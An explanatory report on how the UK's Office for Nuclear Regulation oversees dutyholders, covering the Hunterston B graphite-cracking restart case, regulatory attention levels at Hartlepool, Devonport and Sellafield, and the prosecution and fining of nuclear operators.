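EDF ran Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in North Ayrshire, Scotland, with two reactors, numbered 3 and 4. Each core contained about 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, which formed channels for the fuel and were held in place by interlocking keys and slots. Radiation makes the bricks shrink and eventually crack. If enough of them crack, the channels may distort and obstruct the control rods that shut the reactor down.

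ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) records that the safety case in force in 2018 showed the core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks, but that EDF was supposed to keep the number below 350 to leave a margin. In March 2018, an inspection of Reactor 3 indicated more than 350, though well under 700. EDF's predictions had been too low because it had not allowed for one cracked brick causing its neighbours to crack.

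EDF Energy announced that Reactor 3 "could return to operation" but would stay offline while the company worked with ONR on the longer-term safety case. ONR had not formally refused a restart at that point. In its own account, ONR puts more weight on the breach of the 350 limit, after which the reactor stayed shut pending a new justification. Either way, EDF needed an argument that ONR would accept, and producing one took far longer than the company had expected.

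#### The argument ONR required

EDF's new case for Reactor 3 had to cautiously predict the damage at the end of the next operating period, show that the core could still function with more damage than that, and demonstrate an adequate margin between the two levels of damage. The control rods had to enter the core during normal operation and after an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years.

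EDF proposed to run the reactor for about six months. Its final predictions, at a 99.9% confidence level, compared with the level of damage it had shown to be tolerable as follows:

| Condition of the bricks | After 6 months | After 12 months | Tolerable level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open 6–12 mm | 109 | 224 | 831 |
| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 28 | 200 |
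| Two or more cracks | 49 | 68 | 300 |

A brick with a single narrow crack behaves much like an intact one, so the total in the first row is less alarming than it looks. Bricks with two or more cracks matter more because they can move in more ways. The prediction of 49 was far below the tolerable level of 300, but an earthquake could crack more bricks while the control rods were still going in.

The first version of the case did not deal with this convincingly, according to ONR's *An operational safety case for Hunterston B R3 to a core burn-up* (2020). EDF calculated that a severe earthquake would overload about 400 of the connections between the ends of the bricks. About half were in the upper layers, where new cracks would do little harm. The others could create around 200 more bricks with two or more cracks, bringing the total to about 250. EDF had not properly accounted for another 100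 overloaded connections between the sides of the bricks. If each of those also produced a brick with two or more cracks, the total would reach about 350, above the tolerable level.

EDF maintained that its assumptions were cautious enough for the core to stay within the limit. The graphite inspector and colleagues wanted a number for the margin, so EDF recalculated the strength of the end connections and got a figure about 50% higher. Most of the overloads had exceeded the old strength only slightly, so the new figure eliminated a large share of them. EDF now estimated that the earthquake would badly crack at most about 100 more bricks, bringing the total to about 150, half the tolerable level.

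EDF rescued its argument by raising its estimate of brick strength by 50%, after recently having to cut it by up to 45%. A 45% cut followed by a 50% increase leaves the estimate about 17% below the original, though it is natural to be suspicious of an increase that rescues a company's argument. The inspector questioned EDF's use of a middle value from the strength tests, but found that even the lowest value would not greatly shrink the margin. EDF had also left out friction between the bricks, which would reduce the forces on the connections.

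ONR agreed to the six-month run on 27 August 2020, but the graphite inspector gave EDF's original submission an amber rating because the company had to supply so much extra evidence. The inspector also warned that EDF's method was approaching the limit of its usefulness, and that any case for running the reactor longer should try to quantify the main uncertainties together.

Reactor 4's history shows why such short permissions made sense. EDF shut it for inspection in October 2018 and found the cracking was within the allowance, but still needed a new safety case to restart it. In August 2019, ONR agreed to about four months of operation. ONR's *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019) said the reactor's longer-term condition was still uncertain. ONR had not yet assessed the corrected strength of the connections, and EDF's model did not yet include the rocking of the building in an earthquake. The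 case ONR had found adequate therefore contained assumptions that turned out to be too favourable, and the time limit meant EDF had to submit a new case soon afterwards.

#### The length and cost of the outage

Reactor 3 was shut for about 29 months. EDF spent roughly the first 15 months on inspections and preparing the new safety case, which it submitted on 17 June 2019. ONR's assessment and EDF's further work took the other 14. EDF Energy had first expected the reactor back before the end of 2018, but in its 2018 results it gave a date in the second quarter of 2019 for both reactors.

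The cost is hard to establish. EDF estimated that the Reactor 3 outage would reduce its 2018 output by up to 3 terawatt-hours. At an assumed £50 per megawatt-hour, that would be up to £150 million in lost sales for part of one year, before any savings on fuel or other costs. EDF's *Robust 2019 annual results* (2020) reported that British nuclear output fell by 8.1 terawatt-hours in 2019, but attributed the fall to outages at two stations, Hunterston B and Dungeness B. Centrica, which owned 20% of the fleet, also bore some of the loss, as New Power's *Hunterston stays offline while EDF Energy assesses new core cracks* pointed out.

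EDF got only a short period of further operation from the station in return. On the day ONR agreed to the restart of Reactor 3, the company announced that Hunterston B would stop generating by 7 January 2022, according to EDF Energy. ONR (2020) allowed Reactor 4 about six months of operation in September 2020, and ONR (2021) gave each reactor a final period of about six months in April 2021. The station closed on 7 January 2022, at least a year earlier than previously planned, according to Utility Week's *Hunterston B finally goes offline after 46 years in service*.

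### Choosing how to stop

The four routes differ in how quickly they work and in what someone has to establish before work stops:

| Route | Speed | Evidence needed | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition notice | Immediate, or from a set date | Inspector's opinion that there is a risk of serious personal injury | Dutyholder pays, even if a tribunal later finds no risk |
| LC 31 direction | Within the period ONR sets | A safety reason serious enough to justify a shutdown | Licensee pays while the plant is shut |
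| Permission withheld | No order needed, as work cannot start | A gap in the company's demonstration of safety | Company pays until it closes the gap |
| Offshore duty to suspend | As soon as the dutyholder acts | A significant rise in major accident risk that needs a stoppage to control it | Dutyholder pays, which may tempt it to continue |

A prohibition notice works best for a danger that an inspector can see and describe. Withholding permission works better for a complicated hazard such as graphite cracking, because the company has most of the data and loses money until it explains them. At Hunterston, this gave EDF a strong incentive to improve its safety case without a fine or a court hearing.

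The arrangement could also make a regulator too cautious. ONR loses no electricity sales when it asks another question, but the public might blame it for an accident after a restart. The Hunterston records do not suggest that ONR was asking needless questions, since the dispute over earthquake damage concerned whether the control rods would enter the core. But 14 months is a long time to assess a case for six months of operation. A regulator with this power needs enough specialists to avoid unnecessary delay.

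#### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping work can create risks of its own. Chemical processes may need a controlled shutdown, and ONR also gives the example of a vehicle carrying radioactive material. An inspector may want to ban further transport but let the vehicle reach a safe place first, so a deferred prohibition notice is more suitable than an immediate one. The transport authority can also let a non-compliant load continue its journey.

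Stopping a clean-up job can prolong an old hazard. At Sellafield, a ban on moving packages of nuclear material would prevent an accident during the move but keep the packages longer in a store that does not meet modern standards. Before imposing such a ban, an inspector should compare the risks of moving them and leaving them in place, and consider whether the company could correct the fault without stopping the whole programme.

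A plant that has shut down safely still needs attention before it restarts. ONR changed its usual restart checks for Reactor 3 at Hunterston because the reactor had been idle for more than two years (ONR, *Hunterston B Reactor 3 Periodic Shutdown 2019*, 2020). Inspectors looked more closely at maintenance and at how EDF had preserved the equipment. They also considered whether the staff were still ready to operate the reactor safely.

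## Placing a site under enhanced regulatory attention

Notices, directions and refusals of permission each deal with a particular breach or activity. They work less well for a site whose many failings have a common cause, such as poor leadership, or for a hazard that will take decades to remove. In these cases ONR can supervise the dutyholder more closely across a whole area of its work. It sets a regulatory attention level, which can be routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced.

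The attention level is used to direct inspectors and has no legal force. Moving a site to a higher level creates no new duty or offence. Inspectors keep all their usual powers, so a company under enhanced attention can still receive a notice or face prosecution.

### The three levels

The criteria are in ONR's *Framework for the assignment of regulatory attention levels*, which ONR revised substantially in August 2026. The numbering runs downwards, so level 1 means the closest supervision. For nuclear safety the criteria are:

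| Level | Criteria for nuclear safety |
|---|---|
| 3: routine | The dutyholder manages nuclear risks well, in line with an adequate and up-to-date safety case, and has no repeated history of formal enforcement. |
| 2: enhanced | The level may reflect a rising risk or hazard, recent formal enforcement (especially if repeated), complex issues that need more specialist assessment, or new or long-standing safety issues and the risk of the facilities themselves. |
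| 1: significantly enhanced | The level reflects the same factors, and may also reflect a change in ONR's strategy to reduce hazards sooner, or a sustained failure to deal with long-standing issues despite enhanced attention. |

ONR has separate criteria for workers' health and safety, security, safeguards and transport. A company can reach level 2 for health and safety if, for example, its leaders react to the regulator instead of managing risks themselves, or it repeatedly fails to make agreed improvements. ONR can also set a level for one building or for a company's head office, so a large site may have several levels at once.

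Inspectors work from a list of indicators for each subject, with no formula for combining them. The indicators for nuclear safety include incidents, enforcement action, leadership, the strength of the company's internal challenge, and whether the safety case is adequate and current. An out-of-date safety case can therefore help move a site to a higher level of attention before anything has gone wrong.

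Inspectors who have collected no evidence on an indicator may record this and treat the indicator as routine. This is practical for a regulator that inspects by sampling, but a routine grade may then reflect either good performance or a lack of information.

The criteria also mix fault with hazard. A company can be at level 1 because its managers have failed to improve, or because it has inherited a dangerous building that ONR wants emptied sooner. Readers cannot tell from the level alone which reason applies, and the difference matters greatly when interpreting Sellafield's record.

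### The yearly review

The review begins in October, when each Director of Regulation asks the Heads of Regulation for draft levels. The site's inspector usually writes the draft with colleagues who lead on subjects such as security. In January the director checks the drafts and must approve any level above routine. ONR's Regulatory Leadership Team compares the results across the organisation in February, and ONR tells dutyholders the outcome in March. ONR then includes the levels in the Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report. It can change a level during the year if a site improves or deteriorates.

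The director must confirm that there is enough evidence for an enhanced level and that ONR's plan will return the dutyholder to routine attention "over an acceptable timeframe". If the level has not changed since the previous year, the director asks whether the dutyholder is making progress and, if not, must decide whether ONR's approach is still appropriate.

These are sensible questions, but only ONR staff answer them. The framework does not define an acceptable timeframe or limit how long a site can stay at one level. It also gives the dutyholder no right of appeal, though inspectors can tell the dutyholder what level they are proposing before the decision is final.

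### What changes at the site

ONR can ask the dutyholder to write a structured improvement plan, which ONR then oversees. It may send more inspectors, commission extra specialist assessments, and open regulatory issues at the two most serious grades to track the work. It can also arrange regular progress meetings and invite the dutyholder's internal regulator or safety representatives to say whether they think the plan is working.

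ONR can also make fewer demands of a site under closer attention. Under the framework, ONR should consider changing its inspection plans so that they do not distract the company from returning to routine attention. ONR's *Hartlepool* (2026) describes an inspection of Hartlepool power station that found only minor shortfalls. The station then moved to significantly enhanced attention, and the inspector decided not to rate the inspection so that the station could concentrate on more important work.

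The company still received advice, and the inspector opened a regulatory issue at the lowest grade, so the findings were not lost. But ONR uses ratings as part of the evidence for next year's attention level, and it would weaken that evidence if it often left inspections at its worst performers unrated.

### Why the measure is costly without being a penalty

#### Publicity

Attention levels make the news, though few people outside the industry would notice an amber inspection rating. When ONR raised Hartlepool to enhanced attention in April 2025, Malaysia's Malay Mail reported it in *UK places Hartlepool nuclear plant under enhanced safety scrutiny amid review* (2025). After the next increase, a local article, *Hartlepool Nuclear Power plant comes under special measures* (Wilkinson and Kumar, 2026), reported ONR's view that the plant was safe to operate, but its headline was more alarming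 and used the phrase "special measures", which ONR does not use.

The coverage can continue long after the announcement. Pashby (2026), in *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*, used documents released under freedom of information law to count the incidents EDF reported between January 2025 and May 2026. Of the 36, 35 were rated "without safety significance".

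#### Management time

Managers at Sellafield face heavy demands. ONR (2026) describes senior meetings there between October 2025 and March 2026. Two were about whether Sellafield Ltd could show it had enough staff to maintain nuclear safety, and another was about learning from incidents. Inspectors also met the Chief People Officer to discuss leadership and safety culture, held a workshop on reorganisation and voluntary redundancies, and sat in on three of five board meetings about the old waste silos. ONR agreed to meet the company more often on staffing and on learning.

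Some of these meetings would have happened anyway at such a large site, but they still take managers' time away from the improvements.

#### Charges

ONR recovers the cost of its work with dutyholders from them, under a statutory model described in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). More inspection and assessment at a site should therefore mean a bigger bill for the dutyholder, unless ONR cuts its other work there by the same amount. The report also notes that ONR is reviewing its funding after the Nuclear Regulatory Review.

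The charge pays for inspectors' time and is not a fine. It probably matters little to EDF compared with the income from a running reactor. It is an even weaker incentive at Sellafield, because the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, owns the company and taxpayers meet most of the cost.

### Hartlepool: up two levels in a year

ONR gave three main reasons for raising Hartlepool to enhanced attention in April 2025: conventional health and safety, the number of incidents, and the production of nuclear safety cases. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, ONR also said the decision was unrelated to EDF's plan to run the station for longer. EDF drew up an improvement plan, which ONR oversaw.

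The plan did not work as ONR had hoped. A long, unplanned shutdown of both reactors slowed it, and the numbers of reportable events and of incidents that could have caused serious harm both increased. The shutdown prompted an inspection in December 2025, which is covered in another of ONR's *Hartlepool* reports (2026). The inspector rated management systems red (the worst rating), the handling of incidents and the supervision of operations amber, and general health and safety at work green. In an EDF Energy document from January 2026, Mark Lees of Hartlepool described "a very challenging period" at the station.

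ONR raised Hartlepool to significantly enhanced attention (level 1) on 24 March 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Enhanced oversight for Hartlepool*, two of the reasons are unchanged, health and safety and the number of incidents, but the third is now the delivery of improvements that EDF had already agreed to make. This matches one of the criteria for level 1, a failure to respond to enhanced attention.

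#### How the station could still be safe to operate

ONR maintained throughout that Hartlepool was safe to operate. This is compatible with the highest level of attention because most of the problems concerned injuries and near misses among workers, not the reactors. nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026) quotes the Chief Nuclear Inspector's report of 8 October 2026 to this effect. Some workers had been harmed, and other events had a medium or high potential for harm. A rating of "without safety significance" probably refers to nuclear safety, so Pashby's figures do not show that the incidents were harmless to the people involved.

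ONR also explained that the higher level reflected the extra effort it needed to be confident that the station was safe. At a well-run plant, inspectors can rely on the company's own checks and sample a few of them. If they doubt the company's management systems, they have to inspect more of the plant themselves to be confident that it is safe.

During 2025/26, ONR assessed Hartlepool's updated safety case for the loss of graphite from the reactor cores and let EDF raise the limits on how long the cores could operate. ONR was therefore satisfied with an important part of the reactor safety case in the same year that it lost confidence in the station's management. A poor safety record in one area need not stop a company from getting permission in another, but the red rating for management systems is still worrying because companies also rely on those systems when they prepare safety cases.

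### Devonport: back to routine

ONR had Devonport Royal Dockyard, where the Navy's nuclear submarines go for maintenance, under enhanced attention for safety because of its leadership, governance and decision-making. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) reports that ONR revised its strategy and opened a regulatory issue at the most serious grade. ONR closed the issue in 2024/25 after the dockyard delivered the agreed improvements, then opened another, one grade lower, on governance and on whether the dockyard's internal checks could sustain the improvement.

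ONR reduced its supervision of the dockyard during 2025/26 to see whether the site could manage with less. It returned the site to routine attention that year, citing stronger leadership, better assurance and more effective control of work.

Reducing supervision was a good test. Managers may perform well only because inspectors are watching every week, and a regulator cannot find out whether this is so without watching less. ONR had tested the dockyard's judgement in a similar way over two submarine dockings. It gave permission earlier than the dockyard needed it, once it was confident that the dockyard could decide for itself when docking was safe.

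Devonport may have been easier to improve than some other sites because its main problems were with management. ONR could agree on particular changes and check whether managers had made them. At Hartlepool, EDF had to change how people worked while also dealing with two reactors that were not operating.

### Sellafield, subject by subject

Sellafield has no single attention level. ONR's latest reports give the following picture:

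| Subject | Latest reported level | What ONR is looking for next |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Routine | Normal compliance |
| Cyber security | Enhanced | Five outcomes over two years |
| Three of the legacy ponds and silos | Significantly enhanced | Steady removal of waste at a faster rate |
| Special nuclear materials | Significantly enhanced | Safe, modern storage for old packages |
| Analytical Services, the site's laboratories | Significantly enhanced | Laboratories that can work beyond 2040 |
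| Hazard reduction at old facilities across the site | Enhanced | Timely progress |

#### Physical security

Physical security at Sellafield returned from enhanced to routine attention in February 2025 after a sustained period of better performance. Sellafield Ltd had completed significant upgrades and passed a demanding exercise that tested its physical and cyber defences. The Chief Nuclear Inspector's 2025 report also gives November 2024 as the date of the change, perhaps because inspectors made their decision then and formal approval came later.

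#### Cyber security

Sellafield Ltd's cyber security was under significantly enhanced regulatory attention, the highest level, when a court convicted the company of security offences in 2024. In its 2025 report, ONR said that the company was still not meeting certain high standards, though nothing suggested that the failings had compromised public safety. ONR set seven outcomes for the company to achieve, assessed its progress in November 2025, and then reduced the level of attention to enhanced.

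ONR and Sellafield Ltd have agreed five more outcomes for the company to achieve over the next two years, which should allow its cyber security to return to routine regulatory attention. If the company keeps to that timetable, its cyber security will have stayed under closer than routine attention for more than three years after the conviction.

A company can comply with a legally binding direction and still remain under the closest supervision. EDF's head office has also been at the highest level of regulatory attention for cyber security, and ONR had issued two directions under the security regulations to back up the closer supervision. EDF completed the required work, and in 2025 ONR thought the company could move down a level within the year. After assessing the evidence, however, ONR left EDF at the highest level. It had earlier said that it wanted new management arrangements to be working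 effectively, not merely in place.

#### The legacy ponds and silos

The legacy ponds and silos are old buildings that hold spent fuel and radioactive waste. Sellafield Ltd has to empty them before they deteriorate further. ONR reported significantly enhanced attention in 2025/26 for three of them: the First Generation Magnox Storage Pond, the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo and the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo.

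By 2025 the company was retrieving waste from all four of its legacy ponds and silos for the first time, but ONR found that it had made limited progress towards emptying them at the necessary rate. The company had run into technical difficulties, supplier problems and unreliable equipment.

Sellafield Ltd met its 2024/25 retrieval target at the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo after a long outage to deal with faulty equipment, but told ONR that it could not achieve an important milestone for early retrievals. After discussions with ONR, it produced an action plan for reassessing the milestone.

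ONR's records are unclear about this silo's level of regulatory attention. The 2025 report describes the level as routine in one paragraph, but elsewhere describes the ponds and silos generally as significantly enhanced. The following year's annual report puts this silo at the highest level. Either ONR raised the level in between, or one of the documents is wrong. The discrepancy matters because people outside ONR rely on these levels to judge how a dangerous building is doing.

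#### Special nuclear materials

Progress here has been real but uneven. In July 2024, Sellafield Ltd removed the last package of special nuclear material from Legacy Store 17, an ageing building. It has since begun treating some plutonium residues as waste, which avoids repackaging them in a plant still under construction. ONR agreed to this in October 2025, and the company had put three packages beyond reach by the end of the year.

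Other work has slipped. ONR expected a request in summer 2025 for permission to retrieve acute-risk packages from another old store. By spring 2026 it had received the request but had not given permission, because of delays in testing the equipment and meeting security requirements. Rework on fire protection has also delayed the new plant, on which the long-term plan depends.

#### Analytical Services

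A high level does not always mean that a company has broken the law, as the laboratories at Sellafield show. The site will need to analyse samples beyond 2070, but the company could not guarantee that the existing laboratories, already past their design life, would work beyond 2040. If they failed, much of the clean-up could stop. ONR raised the laboratories to the highest level to make the company deal with the problem early.

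Since then Sellafield Ltd has repaired the roof and ventilation, replaced the main electrical distribution board and cleared out old equipment. ONR expects to return the laboratories to routine attention in 2027 if this continues.

#### Safety at work

Sellafield's recent record on ordinary workplace safety is less encouraging. The Chief Nuclear Inspector's October 2026 report cited the company's industrial safety shortfalls as one reason the industry needs to deliver improvements more consistently. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) gives examples from the six months to September. Lead shielding blocks fell about six metres, and staff found a damaged container of special nuclear material. In September, the main and back-up air supplies both failed during work in an air-fed protective suit, and the operators had to evacuate.

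### Does a long stay at the top level show persistence or weakness?

Sellafield's old buildings would need close supervision even if the company did everything well, because the waste is hard to reach and better management would not make it quick to remove. Under ONR's criteria, the size of the hazard can by itself justify a high level of regulatory attention. It would be odd for ONR to reduce that attention merely because several years had passed while most of the waste was still there.

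ONR also has few better options. A prohibition notice could stop the retrievals that make the site safer, and a large fine would take money from a publicly funded clean-up. Continual pressure at least keeps the work on senior managers' agendas. It has also had some results, as the company emptied Legacy Store 17 and started retrieving waste from every legacy pond and silo.

The external findings are more critical. In October 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, acknowledged progress since its 2018 report. But it could not conclude that Sellafield was yet achieving value for money, because large projects were late and over budget and the company was reducing several risks more slowly than planned. In June 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that Sellafield Ltd had missed most of its annual targets for retrieving waste from several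 buildings, including the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, which has been leaking radioactive water into the ground since 2018.

These findings show that years of ONR's closest supervision were not enough to keep the work on schedule, although the delays might have been longer without it. ONR cannot raise a facility above level 1, so missing another target does not change the level of a facility already there. When the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo missed a milestone, the consequence was a plan to reconsider the milestone. This was a weak deterrent, though it may have been the only realistic response to broken equipment.

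Enhanced regulatory attention appears to work better where the company can fix the problem within a few years and ONR has said exactly what it wants. For cyber security, ONR set seven outcomes and a date for assessing them. For Devonport, it listed the changes it wanted in leadership and governance. For the ponds and silos, ONR's stated aim is "timely hazard and risk reduction", which is much harder to fail. ONR also holds Sellafield Ltd to particular milestones, but these can change.

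Even the successes are hard to attribute to the attention level. Cyber security improved after a criminal conviction, and ONR also credited the leadership of Sellafield's chief executive and chief information security officer. The link is slightly clearer for physical security, because the prosecution was about cyber security, but the company might have carried out the upgrades anyway.

ONR's own performance reporting does not show whether enhanced attention works. In its 2025/26 annual report, ONR marked its commitment on Hartlepool "complete", although the station had deteriorated and moved up a level of attention. It also marked its commitment on EDF's cyber security complete, although EDF stayed at the same level. In both cases, ONR had done the supervising it had promised. A better test would be whether each dutyholder had met its agreed outcomes by the original date. On that test, Sellafield's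 cyber security and Devonport look fairly good, while Hartlepool and the legacy silos do not.

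## Prosecuting, and the Sellafield cyber-security case of 2024

The measures described so far are meant to get a fault corrected or to keep people away from a danger. A prosecution is mainly about the past. The regulator asks a court to punish a dutyholder for breaking the law, even if the dutyholder has since corrected the fault. ONR can prosecute as well as serve a notice, and it may use its earlier advice, letters and notices in court.

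In 2024, ONR prosecuted Sellafield Ltd for failing to follow its own cyber-security plan. The case concerned a security plan rather than a safety case, but the offence has the same form as running a plant differently from the way its safety case describes.

### Deciding whether to prosecute

#### The evidence

In England and Wales, ONR must apply two tests from the Code for Crown Prosecutors, the rules that public prosecutors follow. The first is whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction. According to ONR's *The Role of the Approval Officer in Enforcement Decisions* (2024), this means that a court is more likely than not to convict. Because the court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, ONR has to judge whether its evidence would probably meet that higher standard, allowing for any defence the company is likely to raise. If the evidence fails this test, ONR cannot prosecute,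 however serious the matter.

ONR also looks for at least two separate sources for the essential facts. Scots law requires this for the vast majority of offences, and ONR regards it as a sound principle under English law too, although it is not required there.

The evidential test makes some charges much easier to bring than others. To prosecute the licensee whose safety case missed the cable fire, ONR would have to prove that the safety case was not "adequate", and the licensee could call experts to argue that it was. If the licensee had instead promised to test its fire detectors every month and had not done so for a year, ONR could prove most of the offence from the licensee's own maintenance records.

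The *Energy Act 2013* partly addresses this difficulty by allowing nuclear regulations to require the defendant to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. This makes sense because the company knows what the alternatives would have cost.

#### The public interest

If the evidence is good enough, ONR asks whether a prosecution is in the public interest. It will usually prosecute unless the reasons against outweigh the reasons in favour. The more serious the offence and the more blameworthy the company, the stronger the case for prosecution. ONR considers the harm that could have happened as well as the harm that did, since it may have been luck that nobody died.

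ONR also considers how the offence affects the community, which can mean the people living near a site or a group of workers. It does not consider how a prosecution would affect the company. The cost of going to court can weigh against a prosecution if the likely penalty is small, but it cannot be the only reason not to prosecute. ONR thinks a nominal penalty is very unlikely for a large company.

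National security can complicate a prosecution, because a trial may reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use. ONR does not expect this to prevent many prosecutions, but it may have to agree with the defence which parts of the documents to black out.

Under its enforcement policy, ONR expects to prosecute, or to recommend prosecution in Scotland, in any of these circumstances:

- Someone died as a result of the breach.
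- The gravity of the offence warrants it, taken together with the actual or potential harm or with the offender's record and attitude.
- The offender recklessly disregarded safety, security or safeguards requirements.
- The offender repeatedly committed breaches that created significant risk, or its compliance was persistently and significantly poor.
- The dutyholder managed its legal responsibilities far below the required standard and so created significant risk.
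- The dutyholder did not comply with a notice or direction.
- Someone wilfully supplied false information, or intended to deceive, about a matter that creates significant risk.
- Someone intentionally obstructed an inspector.

ONR will also consider prosecuting to draw attention to a legal duty and deter others, or because a company let a significant risk continue after its employees warned about it.

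A weak safety case is not on this list, so it would have to qualify under one of the broader headings. ONR would probably not prosecute the licensee in the cable-fire example for a first, honest omission if some controls were in place. If the licensee then ignored a direction to protect the cables, ONR would normally prosecute, and the offence would be much simpler to prove.

#### The approval officer

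The inspector who leads the investigation recommends what to do, but a separate approval officer decides. A divisional director appoints the approval officer in writing at the start of the investigation. The officer is usually the delivery lead, a manager responsible for the relevant area of ONR's work, though the director can take the role if the Chief Nuclear Inspector agrees. The officer may consult specialists and a solicitor, and must record any advice. The officer's checklist includes whether the dutyholder has had a chance to give its side.

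This arrangement prevents an investigator who has spent months on a case from making the final decision on it. It is less independent than ordinary criminal justice in England and Wales, where the police investigate and the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to prosecute the more serious cases, because the approval officer works for the regulator. The officer may even be the manager whose inspectors spent years giving the company advice that it ignored. Such a manager might be too eager to prosecute, or reluctant to have those years examined in court.

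Under the Energy Act, only ONR, one of its inspectors or the Director of Public Prosecutions can start proceedings for these offences in England and Wales, unless the Director consents to someone else doing so. A campaign group that thought ONR too lenient would need that consent to bring its own case.

If someone has died, the police decide whether to investigate manslaughter or corporate manslaughter. ONR passes on any evidence that suggests either offence. If the police or the Crown Prosecution Service decide not to pursue it, ONR will normally bring a health and safety prosecution instead.

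#### Scotland and the Crown

In Scotland, the Procurator Fiscal, the public prosecutor, decides whether to prosecute. ONR can recommend a prosecution, but the Procurator Fiscal can also investigate independently and bring a case that ONR has not recommended. Scottish prosecutors also have some milder options that would hardly matter to a power company, including warnings, mediation and fixed penalties of £50 to £300.

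Crown bodies are immune from prosecution, but the Energy Act makes it an offence for anyone else to cause a breach that would have been a crime without that immunity. A contractor whose mistake put a Crown site in breach could therefore be prosecuted even though the Crown body could not.

Public ownership does not by itself give a company this immunity. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) owns Sellafield Ltd, and ONR has prosecuted the company several times.

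#### Directors and managers

A director, manager, company secretary or similar officer commits the same offence as the company if the company broke the law with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. The Energy Act sets this rule for nuclear offences, and section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act sets it more generally.

Consent, connivance and neglect cover different states of mind. HSE's *Identifying directors* explains that consent and connivance both require knowledge and a decision based on it. A director consents if they know the facts that make up the offence and agree to run the business on that basis, even if they do not realise it is illegal. A director who did not know those facts can still be liable for neglect if they ought to have known them.

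If a site has promised ONR a yearly test of its computer systems, a director who reads that nobody has booked the test and leaves it unbooked to save money has consented. A director who is responsible for the testing programme and never asks about it may be guilty of neglect. A director with no responsibility for computers would be much harder to convict.

ONR's policy is to look at the whole chain of management and to prosecute individuals where the evidence warrants it. It can also seek to have directors disqualified. A director can be prosecuted even if the company has not been convicted, according to HSE's *Proceeding against directors, etc*, but the prosecutor must still prove that the company committed an offence. Investigators ask whether the director failed to take obvious steps and whether anyone had warned them.

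In a large company, responsibility for a failing often lies with several people who each knew only some of the facts. A prosecutor may easily prove that the company did not do what it promised, but still be unable to show which officer was at fault.

### How courts set fines

Since February 2016, courts in England and Wales have followed a sentencing guideline for health and safety offences. The Sentencing Council wrote it after finding that judges weighed the relevant factors inconsistently and that some sentences did not fulfil their purposes (Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences response paper*). The guideline is not binding in Scotland, although ONR notes that courts there recognise it as relevant.

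The judge first grades the company's culpability:

| Culpability | Typical conduct |
|---|---|
| Very high | The company deliberately broke the law or flagrantly disregarded it. |
| High | The company fell far short of the standard, for example by ignoring concerns or letting breaches continue for a long time. |
| Medium | The company had systems in place but did not follow them sufficiently. |
| Low | The company did not fall far short of the standard, and its failings were minor. |

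The judge then grades the harm, first by what the offence risked and then by any harm that resulted. These two grades and the company's annual turnover set a starting point and a range for the fine. The judge next considers aggravating and mitigating factors and whether the total is proportionate, and reduces the fine if the company pleaded guilty.

The fine depends heavily on turnover. For the most serious breach by a "large" organisation, with a turnover above £50 million, the judge starts at £4 million and can normally go as low as £2.6 million or as high as £10 million. For a "micro" organisation, with a turnover below £2 million, the starting point is £250,000, according to the British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences*.

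The small company still loses a larger share of its turnover. A fine of £250,000 is at least 12.5% of its turnover, whereas £4 million is 8% of a £50 million turnover and 0.25% of a £1.6 billion one. The Sentencing Council knew that the smallest organisations would pay a larger share, but decided that cutting their fines to match would make the lowest ones too small to punish or deter.

The tables have no separate row for companies far above the £50 million threshold. Mondaq's *Very large organisations sentencing guidelines* explains that until 2025 the guideline said only that it "may be necessary" to go outside the range for them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, courts had limited direction and often reached inconsistent results. Since 1 June 2025, the guideline has said that judges should consider going outside the range, and lawyers expect larger fines as a result. The change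 came too late to affect the Sellafield cyber case.

#### The 2014 appeal by Sellafield and Network Rail

Before the guideline existed, the Court of Appeal had considered how to fine companies with turnovers above £1 billion. In *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014), it rejected appeals by two such companies, Sellafield Ltd and the rail infrastructure company Network Rail, against fines imposed in 2013.

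Sellafield Ltd had installed machines to separate radioactive waste from ordinary rubbish. Each had two detector heads, one for low doses and one for higher doses. The higher-dose head multiplied its reading by a factor that the manufacturer had left at zero, so it registered every dose as zero. Nobody at Sellafield corrected the factor or tested the head during trials. The company sent four radioactive bags to a landfill before an operator found the fault by chance during a training exercise.

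The mistake almost certainly harmed nobody. Anyone who handled the four bags would have received no more radiation than a passenger on a flight to Paris. But the company had missed several easy opportunities to find the fault, and the sentencing judge found its custom "too lax" and to a degree complacent. The Court of Appeal agreed and assessed culpability as medium. The fine was £700,000, or £100,000 for each of seven offences.

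Sellafield Ltd argued that fines of around £1 million were for major disasters. The court replied that a fine has no ceiling and must reflect what the offender can afford. The company had a turnover of £1.6 billion and a profit of £29 million in 2012, so the £700,000 fine was a little more than a week's profit. The court thought this was enough to make the directors and shareholders recognise the seriousness of the offence. If it did not have that effect, a court would have to take that into account when sentencing any later offence.

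Network Rail's offence caused much more harm. A train hit a car at a level crossing in Suffolk and left a ten-year-old boy with a serious brain injury. An assessor had concluded in 2003 that the crossing was unsafe, but for years the company did not install a telephone that would have let users check for trains. It was fined £500,000. The Court of Appeal considered this very generous and would not have objected to a materially larger fine.

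The companies differed mainly in who would ultimately pay a fine. Three multinationals owned Sellafield Ltd through a consortium and took its profits as dividends, so a fine reduced their income. Network Rail had no such shareholders and reinvested its profits in the railway. The court reasoned that fining it would punish nobody directly and might harm the public by reducing investment.

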